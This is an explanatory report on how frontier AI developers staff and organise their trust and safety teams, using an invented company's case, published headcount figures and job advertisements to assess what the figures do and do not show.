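# Staffing and Resourcing of Trust and Safety Teams at Frontier AI Developers

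## What trust and safety teams at AI developers do

A trust and safety team at an internet company writes the rules on what users may do with the service, looks for users who break them, and acts when it finds one. Social networks, marketplaces and dating apps have such teams. Companies that sell access to AI models now have them too, sometimes under another name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its team Safeguards. *What We Do*, a page by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), applies the term broadly to whichever teams decide what content and behaviour a technology company will accept. In *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, an interview study of 47 people in the field, Shulruff and Menking (2026) report that job titles vary from company to company and that most of these professionals are not content moderators.

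Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train and offer AI models at or near the highest level of capability. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's law on such models, defines them more precisely as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

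Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm or break the developer's rules. A model acting harmfully on its own is a separate problem, which a different department mostly handles.

### One case, from rule to referral

Larkfield, an invented company, trains a large model and offers it to the public as a chatbot. One of its users has just lost a job at a warehouse. Over two weeks, he asks the chatbot about employment law, then about the warehouse's shift times, and then about ways to jam its fire doors from outside.

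Larkfield's policy staff wrote a usage policy long before he opened an account. It forbids using the chatbot to threaten people or plan violence. Such a rule is harder to write than it looks, because novelists, historians and worried relatives also ask about violence. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one way to find weak spots. Specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health help the team test the model with difficult prompts, and the team compares the answers with its policy.

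The next step is training the model itself. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, while still answering neutral questions with the operational detail left out. Larkfield's chatbot, trained the same way, explains the law on unfair dismissal but declines to discuss the fire doors. The refusal stops the model from helping, but the man still has his grievance and can search for the information online.

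While the user types, classifiers check the conversation. These are automated systems, often AI models themselves, that flag conversations or files as likely violations. Anthropic builds its own from Claude models and runs several at once, each for a particular kind of harm. A flag can lead to extra instructions being given to the model or, in a narrow set of cases, stop its reply. It can also lead to action against the account. The warehouse case is hard for any such system to catch because no single message clearly shows a violation. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become visible only over a long conversation or across several. For computer use and cyberattacks, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for the account as a whole.

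On the fifteenth day, the account crosses Larkfield's threshold and goes to human review, in which a person examines the flagged material and decides what to do about it. At OpenAI, the reviewer looks at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer then finds a violation or a sign of coming violence, escalates the case for closer examination, or dismisses it. Reading two weeks of chat takes much longer than judging one photograph, which is one reason review is hard to scale.

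Larkfield's reviewer sees a plan and bans the user. A lesser offence might have led to a warning. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists severity, legal requirements and earlier violations as the factors that determine the penalty. Some penalties fall between a warning and a ban. Since November 2026, ChatGPT has responded to requests for sexual material about children with a warning screen and a 24-hour suspension, and repeat offenders risk losing their accounts permanently, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026; CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). Banned users may sign up again, so OpenAI looks for their other accounts and tries to block new ones. If someone uses the model through another company's app, that company is the developer's customer. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* bases warnings to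 such business customers on the level of violations across their entire account, so the warning goes to the business and perhaps never to the individual.

The banned user can appeal. Anthropic asks banned users to log in and fill out a form, and OpenAI takes appeals by email. Someone at Larkfield then has to reopen the case, and if they find that the man was drafting a thriller, Larkfield restores his account.

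The reviewer has meanwhile escalated the file for a possible law enforcement referral, in which a developer reports a user to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI's investigators assess such cases against structured criteria and notify the police when they see an "imminent and credible" risk to others. The company keeps the criteria flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing. The man in the Larkfield case named a building and asked about shifts, so the company calls the police. When users are vaguer, the same staff risk reporting an innocent person or failing to report a dangerous one.

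If he had uploaded a sexual image of a child, Larkfield would have had no choice but to report it. Federal law, in the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), requires a provider to report such material to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearing house, "as soon as reasonably possible" after gaining actual knowledge of it. Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a current copy with notes on amendments, records that Congress extended the duty in 2024 to child sex trafficking and enticement. Congress also raised the fines, to as much as $1 million for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users. But US law does not require providers to scan for the material, as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of disclosures by 15 technology firms, points out. The statute leaves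 each company to decide how hard to look, and a company that looks harder ends up with more to report.

### The jobs this takes, and the jobs next door

The Larkfield case used six kinds of work or had them available if needed. *Key Functions and Roles*, from TSPA, includes most of them among its dozen functions. It has no separate entry for child safety, but the reporting duty makes that work worth treating separately.

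- Policy staff write the usage rules and revise them when a new product or a new kind of abuse exposes a gap.
- Detection engineers build the classifiers, the reviewers' tools and the hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images.
- Enforcement operations staff review flagged accounts, issue warnings and bans, handle appeals, and often manage the outside vendors who do part of the reviewing.
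- Threat investigators trace networks of accounts, as in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), where an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led to a cluster of accounts promoting a sham think tank.
- Child safety specialists deal with abuse material, grooming and the reports to NCMEC.
- Legal response staff answer governments that ask for user data, which OpenAI (2026), in its policy on such requests, releases only on valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

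Legal response means handling demands from the police. It is easily confused with referral, in which the company contacts the police without being asked.

Several other groups at a frontier developer also work on "safety", and their staff tend to be counted with trust and safety staff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly does what its developer did not intend. Alignment researchers work on preventing misalignment. The paper also separates the monitoring of users from two other defences against misuse. Tests of dangerous capabilities establish whether a model could give serious help with, say, a cyberattack, and so whether it needs special safeguards. Information security keeps outsiders from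 stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights could run a copy on private hardware, where no trust and safety team could monitor how it was used.

In practice, trust and safety work overlaps with model development. Anthropic's Safeguards team, for example, tests models before release and advises the people who train them. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, a workshop study with 43 experts, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) distinguish "Responsible AI", which builds safeguards into models, from the daily operations of trust and safety, but acknowledge that many of the jobs are similar.

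### One workforce, counted three ways

Suppose a journalist asks Larkfield how many people work on misuse. The company could give any of the running totals below.

| Group at Larkfield (invented) | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in enforcement operations, threat investigation and child safety | 20 | 20 |
| Employees in policy, detection engineering, legal response, data analysis and product management | 60 | 80 |
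| Vendor staff: contract reviewers and data labellers | 220 | 300 |

The count of 20 includes only employees who handle cases. The count of 80 defines the team roughly as Anthropic does when it describes Safeguards as a team of experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The count of 300 also includes vendor staff, who work for an outside contractor and may do most of the reading.

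Because all of these answers are true, Larkfield could announce that its team has grown fourfold, from 20 to 80, without hiring anyone. It could also end the contract for all 220 vendor staff while its published figure stayed at 80. Part-time work makes the count even less clear. If 30 of the 80 employees are engineers who spend half their hours on payment fraud, Larkfield has only 65 full-time equivalents, where one full-time equivalent is one person's full working time on the task. A staffing figure means little until the company also states which functions it includes, whether it includes vendors, and whether it counts people or hours.

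### How the work differs from moderating social media

Much of the profession's experience comes from social platforms, where for years the standard method was to wait for a complaint and then take the post down, as Kelley and colleagues recount. A chatbot conversation usually has no bystander to complain. OpenAI accepts reports from users and outsiders, but in the warehouse worker's case, only the worker could have made one. Companies therefore rely almost entirely on their own systems for detection, and their reviewers read conversations that users believed were private. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* begins with a woman who felt that she "read people's diaries for a living". With more reviewers, more of these conversations would be read, which raises a privacy concern that does not arise in the same way with public posts.

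The other difference is that the company's own model writes half of the conversation. In a progress report on child safety, Anthropic describes running classifiers on both users' prompts and the model's completions. An AI developer can change what its model will write for every user at once, whereas a social network can only delete what its users write. A good refusal may therefore spare reviewers thousands of cases. However, the developer has fewer remedies after a user has read a harmful answer, because there is no post to take down.

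Hash matching, an older detection tool, works poorly on AI-generated abuse images. It was effective because, as Kelley and colleagues explain, a fairly limited stock of images, several hundred thousand by one estimate, circulated repeatedly. A newly generated image has no hash on file to match. The classifier described in OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* is meant to fill this gap by scoring images that are not in any database.

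Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the EU's law on online platforms. In it, the company complains that the official reporting templates do not always suit such a service. Much of its effort goes into training the model, which it calls "safety-by-design", and a count of moderation decisions leaves that work out.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

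Measures of this work fall into three classes. Input metrics record the resources a company commits, such as Larkfield's 80 employees. Output metrics record what the team does, such as the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists as banned in the first half of 2026. Outcome metrics record effects in the world, such as the number of people injured in attacks that a chatbot helped to plan. Outcomes are what the public cares about, but they are by far the hardest to measure because an attack that never happens leaves little trace.

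Counts of a team's actions don't measure the results of its work. OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) objects in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The figure could reflect more dangerous users, better detection, a lower threshold for referral, or a larger service. Figures for several quarters would help somewhat, and OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

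Inputs such as headcount can mislead in the same way. Technopolis News reports that in early tests with partner companies, OpenAI's new image classifier flagged 48% fewer images and still caught the same number of abusive ones. If every flagged image takes equally long to review, a team with that tool needs about half the reviewing hours to catch the same number. It would review fewer images, and could have fewer staff, without making children less safe. Its capacity, meaning the amount of work of a given quality that a team and its tools can complete in a given time, would stay the same. That capacity can be wasted if the team lacks authority, the power to have its recommendations carried out even against commercial wishes. Its reviewers may spot the warehouse plan, for example, but the company may not act on their warning.

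A staffing commitment is a promise or legal duty to employ a stated number or share of people on safety, or to spend a stated share of money or computing power on it. It fixes an input, so its usefulness for holding a frontier developer to account depends on how closely staff numbers follow capacity, authority and, in the end, harm. It also depends on whether anyone outside the company can check the count.

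## How many people work on misuse: the published and reported figures

Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how many people at a frontier developer work on misuse. Some public figures cover a single team, others cover everyone who does any kind of safety work, and one covers vacancies. They also come from different years, and the companies have grown so quickly that a count from 2024 is a poor guide to staffing in 2026.

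### xAI

The most specific number concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team worked on preventing major harms from misuse, such as a user building a cyberweapon with the model.

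Two people gave the reporters this figure. The investigation drew on internal documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network, along with others who knew Musk's thinking. Musk and xAI did not answer a detailed request for comment, so the company has neither confirmed nor disputed the number. A team of three is hard to miscount. The figure of "dozens" at rival companies is less reliable, because people who knew xAI from the inside were probably not well placed to count OpenAI's staff. Taken literally, "dozens" could also mean anything from 24 to 99 people, which would make the rival teams between 8 and 50 times as large.

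A few other people at the two companies also dealt with misuse, so the total number of staff who might have stopped misuse of Grok was higher than three. A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. X also had safety teams, which repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. Two people told the Post that these teams had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI.

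xAI also had hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's outputs in order to improve them. A company that wanted a large safety number could be tempted to include such people, since labelled examples do help to train a model to refuse. At xAI that would have been badly misleading. In 2025 the company told the team that oversees the tutors to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material, and one employee said that the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

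The figure of two or three is also out of date. xAI began recruiting for the safety team after Grok produced many sexualised images around the new year. It advertised for a manager to handle law enforcement response and for technical staff to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. The number of people it hired is not public.

### Anthropic

Axios' *Help wanted*, from July 2026, counted 32 openings at Anthropic for roles meant to stop people from using AI to cause serious harm. The company was looking for analysts on subjects including chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. One advertisement was for an enforcement analyst on radiological and nuclear harms.

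The 32 openings are weak evidence of how many people already do this work. Anthropic could have 40 people in such roles and be nearly doubling the group, or it could have 300, lose a tenth of them each year, and need about 30 hires a year to replace them. The number of advertisements may also differ from the number of vacancies, because one advertisement can serve for several hires, and a company may post the same job in two cities or leave a listing up after it has stopped looking.

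The advertisements show how Anthropic divides the work. It wants people who know a particular danger well and can think like someone trying to evade detection. A spokesperson told Axios that the job titles name the exact harm because this helps attract the right candidates. OpenAI was recruiting in a similar way for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

Anthropic also told Axios that it employs "hundreds" of people dedicated to safety, but did not say which jobs that includes. The figure could cover the Safeguards team alone, or also alignment researchers and the people who protect the model's weights from theft. Axios describes these staff as stress-testing models and fixing vulnerabilities, which several of those groups do.

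How large a share of the company "hundreds" would be depends on the size of Anthropic, and press coverage of its planned share offering allows a rough estimate. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee at the end of September 2026. The ratio divides twelve months of revenue by the latest reported headcount, so anyone who knows the revenue can work backwards:

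- Revenue from January to June was $16.29 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*.
- Revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.
- Together these make about $33.1 billion. Divided by $6.6 million, that comes to roughly 5,000 employees.
- The last quarter of 2025 is missing from this sum. Mowshowitz's growth rate implies about $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. If revenue was lower in the quarter before that, as seems likely for a company growing this fast, the missing quarter adds at most about 700 people.

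This gives 5,000 to 5,700 employees if the twelve months ended in September. If they ended in June, where the full accounts in the prospectus stop, the same method gives 2,600 to 3,900. The headcount in the ratio may also be older than the revenue. An employee count from the prospectus, if it gives one, would be better than this estimate. But even the rough figure shows that "hundreds" is imprecise, since in a workforce of 5,000 it could mean 200 people (4%) or 900 (18%).

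### OpenAI

The Post's "dozens" is the closest figure to a count of OpenAI staff who work on misuse. An older and better-known figure covers staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of some 30 such staff remained. Most trust and safety work was outside their field.

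Kokotajlo's figure is one person's estimate, made partly from outside the company, which he had left in April of that year. It is good evidence that many AGI safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, but it is no evidence that the company cut the staff who ban accounts. Quoting it as the size of OpenAI's "safety team" can lead readers to confuse the two groups.

Reorganisations make staffing figures harder to compare from year to year. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety left. After the merger, OpenAI could count only the people who were in the old safety group, or it could include researchers who spend part of their time on safety.

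### Google, Microsoft and the social platforms

Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that a trust and safety group at Google had about 250 people. That figure is more than two years old, covers only one group at the company, and does not separate people who worked on Google's AI models from those who worked on its other products.

Microsoft's first transparency report on responsible AI, published in 2024, put the company's "responsible AI community" at more than 400 people, up from 350. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy and the review of new products as well as misuse. A "community" can also include people for whom this is only part of the job, in which case the number of full-time equivalents is lower than the number of people.

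Meta and TikTok have each given totals of about 40,000 people working on safety worldwide. These are by far the largest figures in this field, but they are close to useless for an AI developer because they cover social networks with enormous volumes of public posts to moderate. Meta's total also includes outside reviewers. Meta builds frontier models too, but its total doesn't show how many people watch for misuse of them. Nor is it comparable to the two or three people at xAI, who are one small specialist team rather than a company's whole moderation workforce.

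Reliable figures are even harder to find for Mistral, the French developer, and for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The shortage of figures is not evidence of how many people these companies employ on misuse.

### Olson's estimate across four companies

Only one well-known estimate is meant to cover several frontier developers. Olson (2026) suggests in a Bloomberg column of 18 March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She calls this a rough estimate and finds the imbalance disturbing.

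Olson's numbers circulate second-hand in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous online summary that credits her with a count of roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so the share was 3.4%. Mentat adds that Olson did not disclose her counting method or define "safety", although alignment research, trust and safety, policy and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) are different jobs.

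Without a definition of misuse work, it is impossible to say whether 373 is too high or too low a count of the people doing it. Including alignment researchers would raise the count, while vendor staff and part-timers would probably be missing from it. The count also depends on which companies it covers. If it covered only Google DeepMind, it would leave out trust and safety staff employed elsewhere in Google, where most of them may work.

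Mentat also gives a figure of about 200 for OpenAI, but the summary cites no source, so it is unclear whether the figure comes from Olson. If it is part of her count, subtracting 200 for OpenAI and three for xAI leaves about 170 people at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Four months later, Anthropic alone claimed "hundreds". The company may have hired quickly in between, but it is at least as likely that Anthropic and Olson were counting different jobs.

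The figure of 200 is best left out of any comparison for now because it has no source. An unsourced number has no date or definition, so readers can't tell whether a later number shows growth or a different way of counting. Readers who see the same number on three websites may also mistake it for three separate counts.

The 3.4% figure also goes out of date quickly. According to Mentat, news outlets reported three days after the column that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount in 2026. If the estimate of 5,000 employees for Anthropic is about right, Anthropic alone had nearly half as many employees in the autumn as all four companies had in the spring. A safety team would have had to grow very fast just to keep its share of staff. As a rough guide, Olson's count still suggests that these four companies together had hundreds of full-time safety staff in early 2026, of whom presumably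 only some worked on misuse.

### How far to trust each kind of figure

| Company | Figure | Date | Whom it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Hundreds" | July 2026 | People "dedicated to safety", undefined | Company statement to Axios |
| Microsoft | More than 400 | Published 2024 | "Responsible AI community" | Company report |
| Meta and TikTok | About 40,000 each | 2024 | Safety work on all their services | Company statements |
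| xAI | 2 or 3 | Most of 2025 | AI safety team, which worked on major misuse | Two insiders, in Siddiqui and colleagues |
| OpenAI and other rivals | "Dozens" | 2025 | Teams similar to xAI's | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| OpenAI | About 16, down from 30 | August 2024 | AGI safety staff, a different field from misuse | One former employee, in Fortune |
| Google | About 250 | March 2024 | One trust and safety group | Bloomberg report |
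| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | About 373 | March 2026 | Full-time "safety" staff, undefined | Olson, as summarised by Mentat |
| Anthropic | 32 | July 2026 | Vacancies | Job advertisements, counted by Axios |

Official filings deserve the most trust for the facts they cover, because a company that misstates its workforce in a share prospectus risks lawsuits from investors and trouble with the regulator. The government may not have checked the count, however. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and another that the information is incomplete and may change. The larger weakness is that US rules call for a company's total number of employees, where that is material to the business, but not the number who work on misuse.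 A filing is therefore most likely to help by providing the total headcount needed to calculate the share of staff who work on misuse.

Filings can still include quite exact figures on misuse itself. Fried reports that Anthropic attributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. If Anthropic can estimate that share, it could presumably also count the people who work on misuse.

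Statements by the company come next. Only the company can see its full staff list, and lying outright would be risky when several hundred employees could expose it. Errors usually come from how the company defines the group it counts. A press office that wants an impressive number will choose the widest group that can fairly be called "safety", and "hundreds" barely commits the company to a specific number. These figures therefore tend to overstate the number of misuse staff.

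Insiders who talk to reporters can give figures that are too high or too low. Many have left unhappy, and someone on one team may not know that another team does similar work. Their advantage is that they tend to describe a specific group of people they knew. The two xAI insiders revealed more than Anthropic's spokesperson did because they named a team, a period and a number, although in principle an official statement ranks above an anonymous source. The number of sources who agree also matters, and the xAI figure has two while Kokotajlo's has one.

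Counts from professional profiles rank lower. For these, a researcher searches a site such as LinkedIn for everyone who lists a given employer and a job title that sounds like safety work. Titles vary from company to company, as Shulruff and Menking found, so a search for "trust and safety" would miss much of Anthropic's Safeguards team. Some people leave old jobs on their profiles for years, and contractors may list the client as their employer, both of which inflate the count. Investigators who deal with violent users have good reason not to say where they work, which lowers it. If the researcher publishes the search terms, others can at least repeat the search and track the trend. It is unknown whether Olson used profiles at all.

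Job advertisements are the weakest evidence of team size, though they are often the most detailed documents available to outsiders. They are a good guide to the harms a company worries about and the skills it thinks it lacks. A sudden burst of them is not reliable evidence of a strong team. xAI advertised for safety staff after a year in which its team had two or three people.

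## How the teams are organised

Job advertisements are a better guide to how a team is organised than to its size, because they usually name the hiring department and the new employee's colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough for a rough organisation chart. Much less is public about Google, Meta and xAI. Dates matter for all five companies because teams often change names and an old advertisement can stay online after the team has moved.

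### OpenAI

At OpenAI, at least four groups in different parts of the company deal with misuse.

OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team looks for misuse that existing systems don't catch. *Abuse Investigator*, a job advertisement online in June 2026, describes the team's task as investigating misuse, "especially new types of abuse". Other teams turn the findings into policies and automatic defences. The post was for a specialist in violence and terrorism with at least 12 years' experience, who would also work on-call shifts. One of the team's smaller units, Strategic Intelligence & Analysis, monitors and forecasts abuse and geopolitical risks, according to OpenAI's undated *Technical Intelligence Analyst*. OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist*, online in September 2026, also places child safety in this team. The child safety staff detect material, review it, act against accounts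 and prepare the reports to NCMEC.

Trust and safety operations analysts do the more routine work. They apply the usage policies to difficult cases, handle appeals and user reports, and set up review procedures before product launches. OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Analyst* advertisement, which has closed and probably dates from 2025, placed them "within our Support organization", which helps customers with problems. OpenAI's *Content Integrity Analyst* advertisement, from early 2026, did the same. The labels changed in three later OpenAI advertisements: *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst*, *Technical Operations Analyst* and *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations*.

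| Advertisement | Date | Name of the operations team | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust & Safety Analyst | Probably 2025 | Trust & Safety operations | Support |
| Content Integrity Analyst | Early 2026 | Trust & Safety Operations | Support |
| Global Safety Response Operations Analyst | Online June 2026 | Trust, Safety & Risk Operations | User Operations |
| Technical Operations Analyst | Online August 2026 | User Safety & Risk Operations | Trust & Safety |
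| Senior Operations Analyst | Online September 2026 | User Safety & Risk Operations | Trust & Safety |

The September advertisement lists Support as one of the team's partners, so the analysts had probably left that department by then. The order in which the team names came into use is less certain. OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst* was already using "Trust, Safety & Risk Operations" by August 2025, and recruiters may have copied old text into new advertisements. Anyone who searched for a single team name across these years would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had created or closed a team.

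Legal staff handle emergencies at OpenAI. In September 2025 the company advertised for an *Emergency Threat and Law Enforcement Response Specialist* to assess cases in which investigators or the police saw an imminent threat of physical harm. The same person would answer police requests for user data, so one job can cover both legal response and law enforcement referral. OpenAI's *Violence Risk & Legal Response Lead* (2026), posted in April, was for a more senior role in the same department, setting the thresholds for referring violent users to the police and advising on individual high-risk cases. OpenAI wanted at least 15 years' experience, mainly in assessing threats, and did not ask for a law degree.

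OpenAI's Product Policy team writes the rules for users. *Product Policy* (2026), a July advertisement for a youth policy manager, lists the post under the Product department and makes the team responsible for developing and enforcing the rules. In practice, other teams do much of the enforcement. The manager described in OpenAI's *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager*, online in June 2026, would write enforcement standards and reviewers' instructions on biological misuse, and would work with Intelligence and Investigations, User Operations and several other teams. A separate Model Policy team, which decides how the model should respond, belongs to a research group called Safety Systems, according to OpenAI's undated *Model Policy Manager*.

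If the warehouse worker from the Larkfield example had used ChatGPT, Product Policy would have written the rule he broke, and Model Policy would have helped shape the refusal he received. An investigator or an operations analyst would have read his chats. Someone in Legal would probably have advised on whether to call the police, the decision at issue in the Tumbler Ridge case. Each handover takes time and may lose some of what the first reader noticed. But an expert in threats and an expert in ChatGPT abuse can each catch things the other would miss.

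OpenAI has also reorganised teams that work alongside Trust & Safety. According to Stan, the merger of safety and research in July 2026 was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The Financial Times reported that in the same month OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Neither change seems to have moved the people who ban accounts, since the job advertisements from August and September still place them in Trust & Safety or in Intelligence and Investigations. But the biosecurity policy manager was meant to work with both Preparedness and Safety Systems, so reorganising either group can still change whom the misuse staff ask for help.

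### Anthropic

Anthropic keeps most of this work in one department. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, names the Safeguards team as the one that monitors use and enforces the rules. The team used to have a more conventional name. A 2024 advertisement, *Product Policy Manager, Bio, Chem, and Nuclear Risks*, was for a "Trust and Safety policy manager". Both names were still in use in July 2026, when the listing for *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) gave the department as "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)".

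Within Safeguards, people specialise both by type of work (policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence or engineering) and by type of harm. For example, an enforcement analyst for cyberattacks is expected to tell the policy staff about gaps in the rules and the engineers about the classifier's mistakes. The Threat Intelligence team, led by Jacob Klein, takes on the most serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* (undated), it receives leads from the enforcement analysts, detection tools and outside partners, and tries to work out who is behind the activity. The team also attacks Anthropic's own safeguards to find new ways around them, according to Klein's speaker profile, RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the team's September report, contains cases from seven areas, including surveillance, conventional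 weapons and biological misuse.

Anthropic's job advertisements from 2024 to 2026 partly show who covers which harm. Anthropic may not have filled some of these jobs.

| Harm | Writing the rules | Enforcing them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Manager for biological, chemical and nuclear risks (2024) | Enforcement analyst (July 2026) |
| Chemical weapons and explosives | Policy manager (April 2026) | Analysts (July 2026) |
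| Fraud and scams | Policy owner in the Integrity & Authenticity team (2026) | Enforcement analyst on the account abuse team (July 2026) |
| Cyberattacks | Dangerous Asymmetric Harms team (2025) | Lead, analysts and contractors (July and August 2026) |

The jobs have become narrower. In 2024 one policy manager was to cover biological, chemical and nuclear risks together. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) limited one post to chemical weapons and explosives. The case for narrow jobs is strongest where harmless and dangerous requests look alike. A nuclear engineer can tell whether a question about shielding comes from a textbook or makes sense only to someone handling stolen material. A generalist would have to guess, and would risk banning students or letting a dangerous user continue.

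However, narrow jobs make a team less flexible. A nuclear specialist can't take over the malware queue when it doubles, and if only one person understands a subject, nobody can cover for them when they're on holiday. Anthropic seems aware of this, since it warned applicants for the cyber job that they might later work on other harms and might have to respond to urgent cases at weekends and on holidays.

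Some harms also fit these divisions badly. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Fraud & Scams* (2026), a job advertisement posted on 13 July, says that the company was handling fraud "reactively and in fragments", and that payment fraud, abuse of promotions and scams against third parties had no single owner. A criminal who pays with a stolen card and then uses Claude to write scam messages commits more than one of these offences from one account. The new analyst was to coordinate this work. The advertisement is good evidence of a gap, because companies rarely exaggerate their own problems when recruiting. Anthropic still lacked a proper enforcement programme for a common crime, even though it said that month that its safety workforce numbered in the "hundreds".

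### Google, Meta and xAI

Google has a central trust and safety group and also has safety staff in Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the Gemini models. In an April 2024 memo, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the research division's Responsible AI teams into DeepMind and other responsibility teams into the central group. A third group, Google Threat Intelligence, mostly tracks hackers, but in January 2025 it also published a report on how state-backed groups had tried to misuse Gemini. The memo is more than two years old, and it is unclear how Google now divides work on a Gemini case among the three groups.

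Meta offers its chatbot inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and relies partly on staff who serve the whole company. The clearest evidence of this is a Reuters investigation from August 2025, which found that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved internal chatbot rules that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members into the group that builds generative AI products. That team worked on more than misuse, so breaking it up does not show that Meta had fewer people enforcing its rules.

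xAI merged with X in March 2025, so the developer of Grok and the social network where many people use it have the same owner. They did not have one safety team, as the confusion that Siddiqui and colleagues found among X's safety staff shows, and xAI later recruited separately.

### Three ways to organise the work

Larkfield could put all its misuse staff in one central team, spread them across the groups that build its products, or share a team with a social network under the same owner. Real companies mix these designs. Anthropic is closest to having a central team, and Meta and xAI are closest to having a shared one. None of the five clearly has a purely spread-out design, but OpenAI has some of its features, with policy staff in the Product department and, until some time in 2026, operations analysts in Support.

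A central team is the easiest way to build up rare expertise. If each of Larkfield's five products produces four nuclear cases a year, no product group will hire a nuclear specialist, but a central team with twenty cases might. A central team can also ban a user from all five products at once. However, it may hear about a new product too late. Anthropic has avoided this at least once. Tests of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer showed that it could help people send spam, and Anthropic built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts before releasing it. This is a single success that the company chose to report, so it doesn't show how often the team finds out too late.

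Spreading specialists across product groups makes it quicker to fix a product's design. A specialist who sits with the designers of an image editor can object on the first day, when a change takes an afternoon. But that specialist may know image editors far better than child abuse or fraud, and may not notice that a user banned from the editor has moved to the chatbot.

The larger weakness is the specialist's lack of independence, because their manager wants to launch the product and may also decide their pay. Support has a milder conflict of the same kind. OpenAI's advertisement for trust and safety analysts gave "delivering the best possible experience to our users at scale" as a goal alongside keeping them safe. The two goals are usually compatible, but they conflict when an analyst wants to suspend a large customer that has asked Support for help.

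A central team is more independent only if its head can take disputes to someone above the product managers. If the head reports to the person in charge of launches, centralising the team does little to protect its independence. A central team is also easier to cut, because one decision can affect everyone in it.

Sharing a team with a social platform gives a developer staff who already work nights, file reports to NCMEC and have police contacts. Staff can also see what happens to the model's output on the platform. If someone uses Grok to make an abusive image and posts it on X, staff with access to both systems could find the prompt, the image and the people who shared it. A separate AI company would need help to do this, so a shared team may be the fastest arrangement for handling this kind of misuse.

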